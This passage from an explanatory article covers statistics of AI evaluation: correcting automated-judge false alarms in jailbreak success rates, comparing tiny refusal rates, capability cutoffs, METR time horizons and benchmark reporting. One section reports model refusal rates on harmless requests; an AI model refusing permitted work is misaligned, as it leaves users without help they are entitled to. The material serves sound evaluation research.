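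*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In the invented example, the precision is 10/14.5 for model A and 10/23.5 for model B, and both corrected rates are 10%. To estimate precision on real data, the researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies that one automated judge had flagged, from four models under five kinds of attack. People rated 1,437 of these replies, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). In one case, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the correction.

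The corrected rate can still be too low, for two reasons. First, the correction can't restore harmful replies that the judge missed, and the study didn't measure those because people labelled only flagged replies. If the judge caught 80% of harmful replies instead of all of them, the corrected rate for both invented models would be 8%, not 10%. Second, the correction can discount too much when a request has several flagged replies. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but five flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply 71% of the time if the errors were independent. The study recommends collecting several flagged replies before counting a request as a success.

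Its title comes from a test in which four other judges did only slightly better than chance on these labelled replies, which were balanced between harmful and harmless. The replies were difficult cases because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. The same four judges would therefore do better on a model's ordinary output.

Beyer and colleagues point out that extra attempts make false alarms more damaging, because every additional reply is another chance for the judge to err. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply and independent errors, a model that never wrote anything harmful would still be marked as harmful on about 98% of requests if each were tried 392 times. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one model scored 0% under all three judges when it answered each of 50 unmodified requests once. When it answered each request 100 times, keyword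 matching gave 100% and the rubric judge gave 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and informally put the true figure at about 42%. By that estimate, roughly half of the 100% was false, but the rest was a real weakness that single attempts had missed.

### Rates close to zero

The best models now do so well on some safety tests that only tiny failure rates separate them. Developers also test for the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model in November 2025, includes refusal rates of 0.23% and 0.05% for two models on harmless requests. The rates differ by only 0.18 percentage points, but the first model refuses almost five times as often as the second. As shares of requests answered, the same results are 99.77% and 99.95%, which look nearly identical.

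The ratio is a fair description for someone who expects a million harmless requests, since 2,300 refusals would cause many more complaints than 500. But it depends on very few events. If each model received every request once, the smallest test that could produce both rounded figures has 2,128 requests, with five refusals by one model and one by the other. The table gives sign test results for a test of this size and for larger ones, assuming the models never refused the same request.

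| Requests | Refusals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,128 | 5 and 1 | 0.22 |
| 3,900 | 9 and 2 | 0.07 |
| 6,000 | 14 and 3 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 23 and 5 | 0.001 |

The same two percentages are weak evidence of a difference between the models in the first row and strong evidence in the last. If many of the requests are variants or translations of one another, the evidence is weaker than the same number of unrelated requests would provide.

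Measuring rare events also requires an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly recorded a refusal in 0.18% of one model's replies and in none of the other's, that error alone would create the entire gap. An error rate that small would hardly affect a comparison between rates of 40% and 50%.

### Capability cutoffs

Some developers also publish safety frameworks, which set cutoffs for dangerous abilities at which a model needs stronger protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI commits to putting sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a High model.

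These levels describe what a model could do in the world, and no test measures that directly. The company's staff have to choose tests that stand in for it and decide which results would count as reaching the level. The final yes or no therefore depends on several earlier cutoffs, such as what counts as solving a task and how many tasks are enough.

A low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Say that a model fails a dangerous task in all ten trials. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when

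p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four could easily have produced the same result. For larger numbers of trials with no success, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. Repeating one task also reveals nothing about other tasks, so ten failures at one task are less reassuring than one failure at each of ten.

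Chance matters most for models whose true success rate is near the cutoff. If a model must succeed in at least 10 of 20 trials to be judged to have an ability, two identical models with a true success rate of 50% would get different verdicts 48% of the time. A model with a true rate of 45% would reach the cutoff in 41% of tests, and one with a rate of 55% would miss it in 25%. If the company tested both, there would be a 10% chance that only the weaker one reached it.

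A fixed cutoff helps a company decide from a test score whether to release a model. If the company sets the cutoff in advance, it will find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result later, when it has already spent the money and a rival has just released a product. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept its word. These are strong reasons to have a cutoff, even an arbitrary one, just as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful although nothing special happens at that speed.

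The verdict becomes misleading when people read it as a description of the models. A model that just misses the cutoff gets the same verdict as one that fails every trial, even though it is far more like a model that just passes. Scores and their uncertainty intervals are better for comparing models, and the verdict should be used only for the decision it was meant for.

A company can also account for uncertainty by requiring proof that a model is below the line. If the line is at 20%, a model that fails ten out of ten trials would not qualify, because the upper bound on its success rate is 26%, but a model that fails 14 out of 14 would. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant line, although it had not established that it had. This kind of rule makes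 a dangerous release less likely, but it also restricts some harmless models.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a capability in hours instead of percentages. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. People often cite the graph of this trend in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

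The version that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, people typically made about four timed attempts at a task, and METR averaged the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had to use an expert's value instead. Each model then tried every task several times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

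probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are chosen separately for each model so that the curve fits its results. The probability is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The choice between 50% and 80% can reverse a comparison, as two invented models show:

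| | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Model B | 1 | 4 hours | 1 hour |

Model A can sometimes do very long tasks but is erratic on short ones. It leads by a factor of two at one level and trails by the same factor at the other.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

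METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, it estimated that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths (METR, 2026). This fits the rule that 300 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

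METR has revised both its tasks and its method. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). The new doubling time is just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

In March, METR corrected its curve fitting by removing a penalty that had made every curve too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In a post about the correction, METR (2026) also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Fitting different curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely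 because of a handful of tasks on which it had done very well.

The fitted curve itself can mislead, because better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. In one of METR's checks, the researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the mistakes made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

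The estimates became less certain as models neared the limit of what the test could measure. No task was longer than 30 hours, and few were close to that length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra works at METR but does not take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

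*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, presented new evaluations of public models in November. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks extend the scale, but their lengths are harder to establish. METR's March analysis found that about 80% of its estimated lengths in the older set were within a factor of four of the true value, a range in which a task estimated at eight hours could take two.

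Equal ratios on the scale may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with a curve that let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the standard one.

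The growth rate seems to be more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons, so it doesn't change the growth rate. The error would affect the growth rate if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

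A shared error does matter when a decision depends on a fixed number of hours. If the error is a factor of 2.3, a model measured at eight hours could really be at 3.5 hours or at 18. At a doubling time of 131 days, that factor equals about five months of progress, so a developer that planned to add safeguards at eight hours could add them about five months too early or too late.

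## Reporting that exposes scoring artifacts

Readers can't tell from two models' percentages alone whether rounding, luck or a scoring fault produced the gap between them. They can often find out without running either model, but only if the evaluator also publishes counts, the score for each item and the models' replies.

### What evaluators publish now

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A language model screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts chose the final set and read it. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was used in 81.3% and was the only metric in 40.7%, which left readers of those papers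 with no partial-credit score to compare it with.

These percentages are approximate because the experts often disagreed. Two of them read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing on about 76% of papers. Even if the true share of papers with uncertainty estimates or tests were twice as high, most papers would still have neither.

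Company announcements of new models, which the review doesn't cover, can disclose even less. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI disclosed nothing about the benchmark's composition. If the two models had different results on a fifth of the tasks, reliably detecting a 4.6-point gap would take about 740 tasks. Without knowing the number of tasks, readers can't judge whether the lead is due to chance.

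Reports on agents often omit failed attempts. Liu cites an audit by Masters and colleagues, which found that none of 50 code repositories for agent research reported failed or skipped runs. The audit also found that applying a different reporting rule to the same agent records could reverse a ranking.

Leaderboards can also omit the settings that produced a score. None of the forecasting leaderboards that Sikder and Pillutla examined records how much past data each model received. When they cut that history to 512 time steps, the errors of two models rose by 15%, which is more than the 11.8% spread across the top ten of the GIFT-Eval leaderboard. However, the intervals around the 15% figures are wide and start near 4%.

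### Ten entries for a results table

The table lists what an evaluator could publish beside a headline score, and the artifact that each entry helps a reader to find.

| Entry | Artifact it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Number of items and number correct | A rounded gap that comes from a few answers |
| Unrounded scores with intervals | A lead small enough to be luck |
| Items that only one of the two models got right | A gap that looks clear, or unclear, only because the analysis ignored the pairing |
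| Number of runs | A lucky run, or the best of several |
| Share of answers extracted and of episodes graded | Correct work that the software stored as a failure |
| Results under another extraction rule | A gap that comes from formatting |
| Results at several cutoffs | A lead that exists at only one cutoff |
| A continuous metric beside an all-or-nothing one | A gap that the all-or-nothing rule enlarged or hid |
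| Grader version, with a list of changed grades | Old and new scores that different graders produced |
| Stored outputs | Faults that nobody had thought to check for |

Two of the entries apply only to some tests. A multiple-choice test that records a single letter has no cutoff to vary, and a continuous metric requires partial marks or the model's probabilities.

Reporting the percentage graded alongside accuracy can prevent a wrong conclusion. Liu suggests that the leaderboard entry for HAL's general-purpose agent should have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". That would have shown readers that the agent's 13-point deficit was not established, because with 49% ungraded, its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 30% to 79%.

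Liu also wants leaderboards to name the grader version and task data version for each score. Anyone who regrades old results should publish the changes task by task, and the regrading program should stop without printing a score when too many replayed steps fail. The developers of τ²-bench already do part of this. They published before-and-after tables when they regraded the banking tasks, and they now keep version 2.0 results on a separate page from older ones.

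Stored outputs are the most useful thing to report because outsiders can use them to test scoring rules the evaluator never considered. But they need labels, and Liu recommends marking each recorded action as coming from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors inside the dataset, where people who download it will find it. Releasing the code as well isn't a complete check, because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty score.

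Xu and colleagues propose publishing a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER, beside the raw ranking. It lists their corrected scores, rank intervals and tiers, along with the share of resampled rankings in which each model takes each place. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the next entry in 26.4%. These figures show that first place was close to a three-way draw. More than one model was in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks the researchers examined.

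Benchmark designers can use the same work to choose the number of tasks. The expected inflation of the top score is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.45 on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail. It would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the owners did to limit leaks into training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for that part. The audit trail would expose faults in the tasks themselves, which even a perfect record of runs and extraction rates would not show.

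### Official guidance and research proposals

RULER, Liu's checks and Ganhotra's audit trail are proposals from individual researchers, and no leaderboard has to adopt them. The closest official equivalent is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, voluntary guidance released as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. NIST accepted comments until March 31 and does not appear to have issued a final text by early December. The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July still cites the draft. In November, NIST opened comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do things ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI).

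The last part of AI 800-2, on analysing and reporting results, recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make repeated attempts at each item a basic requirement and to have reports show how much the results on each task vary. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Suppose two agents both average 70%, but one always completes the same seven tasks out of ten, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. With repeated results for each task, the first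 agent's owner can see which three tasks to give to someone else.

The Network's guidance is also official, though it does not cover the interpretation of results. Under the guidance, evaluators should test automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. They should also record any change to a prompt or marking scheme, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter for the companies that have signed it because, according to the Network, it requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity.

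Research supports the remaining entries. Bean and colleagues recommend checking extraction programs for accuracy and bias, and measuring separately how well models follow the required format. Ho's work on school proficiency rates and Schaeffer and colleagues' work on emergent abilities support using several cutoffs and a continuous metric.

Developers have started to write their own guidance. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Safety claims therefore need the same reporting entries.

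### Checking a three-point lead

Suppose that a published table gives model A 87 and model B 84 on a set of science problems with numerical answers. An answer is correct if it is within 1% of the reference. Here is an invented full report of the same test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 87 | 84 |
| Correct answers out of 500 | 433 | 422 |
| Unrounded score, with 95% interval | 86.6% (83.3 to 89.3) | 84.4% (81.0 to 87.3) |
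| Problems that only this model got right | 41 | 30 |
| Runs | 1 | 1 |
| Replies with a readable answer | 498 | 480 |
| Grader version | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Correct under a better extraction rule | 434 | 435 |
| Same rule, tolerance of 0.1% | 421 | 423 |
| Same rule, tolerance of 5% | 441 | 440 |
| Same rule, average partial credit | 0.875 | 0.874 |

Partial credit here falls steadily from 1 for an exact answer to 0 for an error of 10% or more. The evaluator has stored all 1,000 replies.

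The easiest check is to recompute the lead from the published counts. Model A leads by 11 problems, or 2.2 points, so rounding added 0.8 points to the reported lead of 3. Both models were tested on the same problems and scored with the same grader version, so a mismatch in either can't explain the lead. But 20 of model B's replies had no answer the grader could read, which is more than model A's lead of 11, so a better extraction rule could put model B ahead.

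If the evaluator has published the marks for each problem, a reader can next compare the models problem by problem in a few seconds. The models' marks differ on 71 problems, of which model A got 41 right and model B got 30. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.24, and the paired interval for model A's lead runs from −1.1 to +5.5 points. A reader could stop here and conclude that the test hasn't shown which model is better. The unreadable replies are still worth checking, because they might contain an error that would affect every later comparison with model B.

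Re-scoring the stored replies takes some human time but no new model runs. Here, the better extraction rule finds an answer in 17 of the 22 unreadable replies. Of those answers, 14 are correct, 13 of them from model B, which puts model B one problem ahead. Someone has to read the 22 replies and a sample of the previously readable ones to check that the new rule hasn't accepted wrong answers. The models stay within two problems of each other at all three tolerances, and their partial credit is almost equal, so the near-tie doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff.

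Rounding produced 0.8 points of the published gap, and the rest disappeared when the program could read model B's answers. The models may still differ, because the new interval for model A's lead runs from −3.3 to +2.9 points.

If model B's 20 unreadable replies had contained no answers, model A would have kept its 11-problem lead after re-scoring, and any further checks would have required more runs or new problems. Running each model ten times could show whether model A does better on these 500 problems, but testing whether it does better in general would require new ones. If each model ran once per problem and the two disagreed at the same rate as here, an evaluator would need about 2,300 problems to reliably detect a true gap of 2.2 points. An evaluator who can't test that many should report the gap as unresolved.

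A larger test could have confirmed the lead. With 5,000 problems and the same proportions, the disagreements would split 410 to 300, and the paired interval would run from 1.2 to 3.2 points. If model B's 200 unreadable replies contained no answers, and the lead held at other tolerances, luck and scoring would no longer be good explanations for it.

### Cost, secrecy and long tables

Most of the ten entries take very little work because the evaluator already has the data. Liu says each proposed check takes a few lines of code. Repeated runs are the main exception, but evaluators can limit them to models with similar scores. Running all 173 SWE-bench Verified entries four more times would take 692 runs, while repeating only the 13 in the top tier would take 52. The evaluator should then compare those 13 on the new runs alone, because some reached the top tier partly through a lucky first run.

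Small organizations may not be able to afford good tests of expensive agents. The Network notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A cheap test with a wide uncertainty interval is still useful if the evaluator publishes the interval.

Deciding what to keep secret is a harder problem. If developers can see the test questions, the answers may end up in a model's training data. For this reason, NIST withholds test data from developers in an evaluation program it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But private methods, code and data are harder for other people to scrutinize, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. For example, the mostly private problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath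 contained many errors that earlier reviewers had missed.

An evaluator can publish the number correct, the split of disagreements, the share of readable answers and the grader version without revealing any questions, even for a completely secret test. It can also publish the mark for each item under an anonymous number, which is enough for a paired comparison. None of this would show that a reference answer is wrong, so someone outside the organization also needs access to the questions and replies, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

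HAL publishes its agent records in encrypted form, along with a script that anyone can use to decrypt them. The encryption probably keeps the text out of most automatically collected training data, though it would not stop a developer who wanted to train on the records. Because the script is public, Liu was able to find the grading faults without special permission.

Ganhotra argues that companies should hold their internal benchmarks to the same standard when they use the scores in an announcement. They have a legitimate reason to hide the tasks, particularly if those contain customers' code, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of tasks or the size of the interval.

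A leaderboard can show each model's score, interval, tier and share of attempts graded, and put everything else in a file that software can read, since a table with ten entries for each of 50 models would be unreadable. For the two invented models, one line could give the most important facts: 433 and 422 correct out of 500, 41 problems that only the first got right and 30 that only the second did, and 2 and 20 unreadable replies. Paired counts are hard to list on a large leaderboard, because 50 models form 1,225 pairs, but publishing every model's mark on each item lets readers calculate the counts for any pair they need.

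### Choosing the scoring rule in advance

A longer report also gives developers more numbers to choose from. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them with ten independent metrics at the 5% significance level. The chance that at least one metric shows a significant lead for a particular model is

1 − 0.975^10 = 22%

Metrics computed from the same answers overlap, so the real chance is usually lower. But the developer can also choose among prompts, cutoffs and ways of treating unreadable answers, which can raise it.

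The choice of rule can also change how many models share the lead. On GIFT-Eval, Sikder and Pillutla found three entries in the top tier when they ranked by average place, as the leaderboard does, and 17 when they used a rule that depends only on each entry's own errors.

Evaluators can remove much of this freedom by naming the main scoring rule before they see any results. Their plan should be specific enough that another person could calculate the same score from the same replies. It should fix the items, the prompt, the number of runs, the extraction rule, the treatment of unreadable answers, the cutoff and the statistical test. Evaluators should base the main comparison on the named rule and use other metrics as checks. A developer can still advertise a more flattering metric, but readers will know it wasn't the one chosen beforehand.

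Sikder and Pillutla worked this way in their experiment on shortened histories. They fixed the estimate and the tests in advance, used a predetermined rule to pick 12 of the 70 test configurations for exploration, and kept the other 58 for confirmation. One model's error rose by 22.2% on the exploratory set and by a smaller but still clear 14.0% on the confirmation set.

A split like this also helps when evaluators need to adjust a test after seeing early replies. The Network allows them to refine prompts and marking schemes at that stage. This is sensible because nobody can foresee every format a model will use. If they make the adjustments on a separate set of items and then freeze the rule, the adjustments can't favour a model through luck in the final results.

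Choosing a scoring rule in advance doesn't prevent artifacts. Model A's 11-problem lead over model B would still have been an artifact if the evaluator had named the original extraction rule in advance. In that case, the evaluator should publish the result under the original rule, then the corrected one, with a list of every changed grade. Corrections can also introduce bias if a developer looks only for faults that hurt its own model. To avoid this, the evaluator should apply the new rule to every model's replies and have someone check the changed grades without knowing which model wrote each reply.

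It can also be hard to prove that a plan was written before the scores were known. Anyone can privately run a model on a public benchmark, look at the scores and then write a plan to fit them. A dated plan held by an outside organization is more convincing if that organization also runs the test, or if the test items were secret until after that date.

A plan for one benchmark also doesn't control which benchmarks a developer reports. A developer could write an honest plan for each of 20 independent benchmarks and publish only the best result. Even if its model were no better than a rival, it would have about a 40% chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one. A public register of planned evaluations would let readers see the other 19, but only if developers registered every test before running it.
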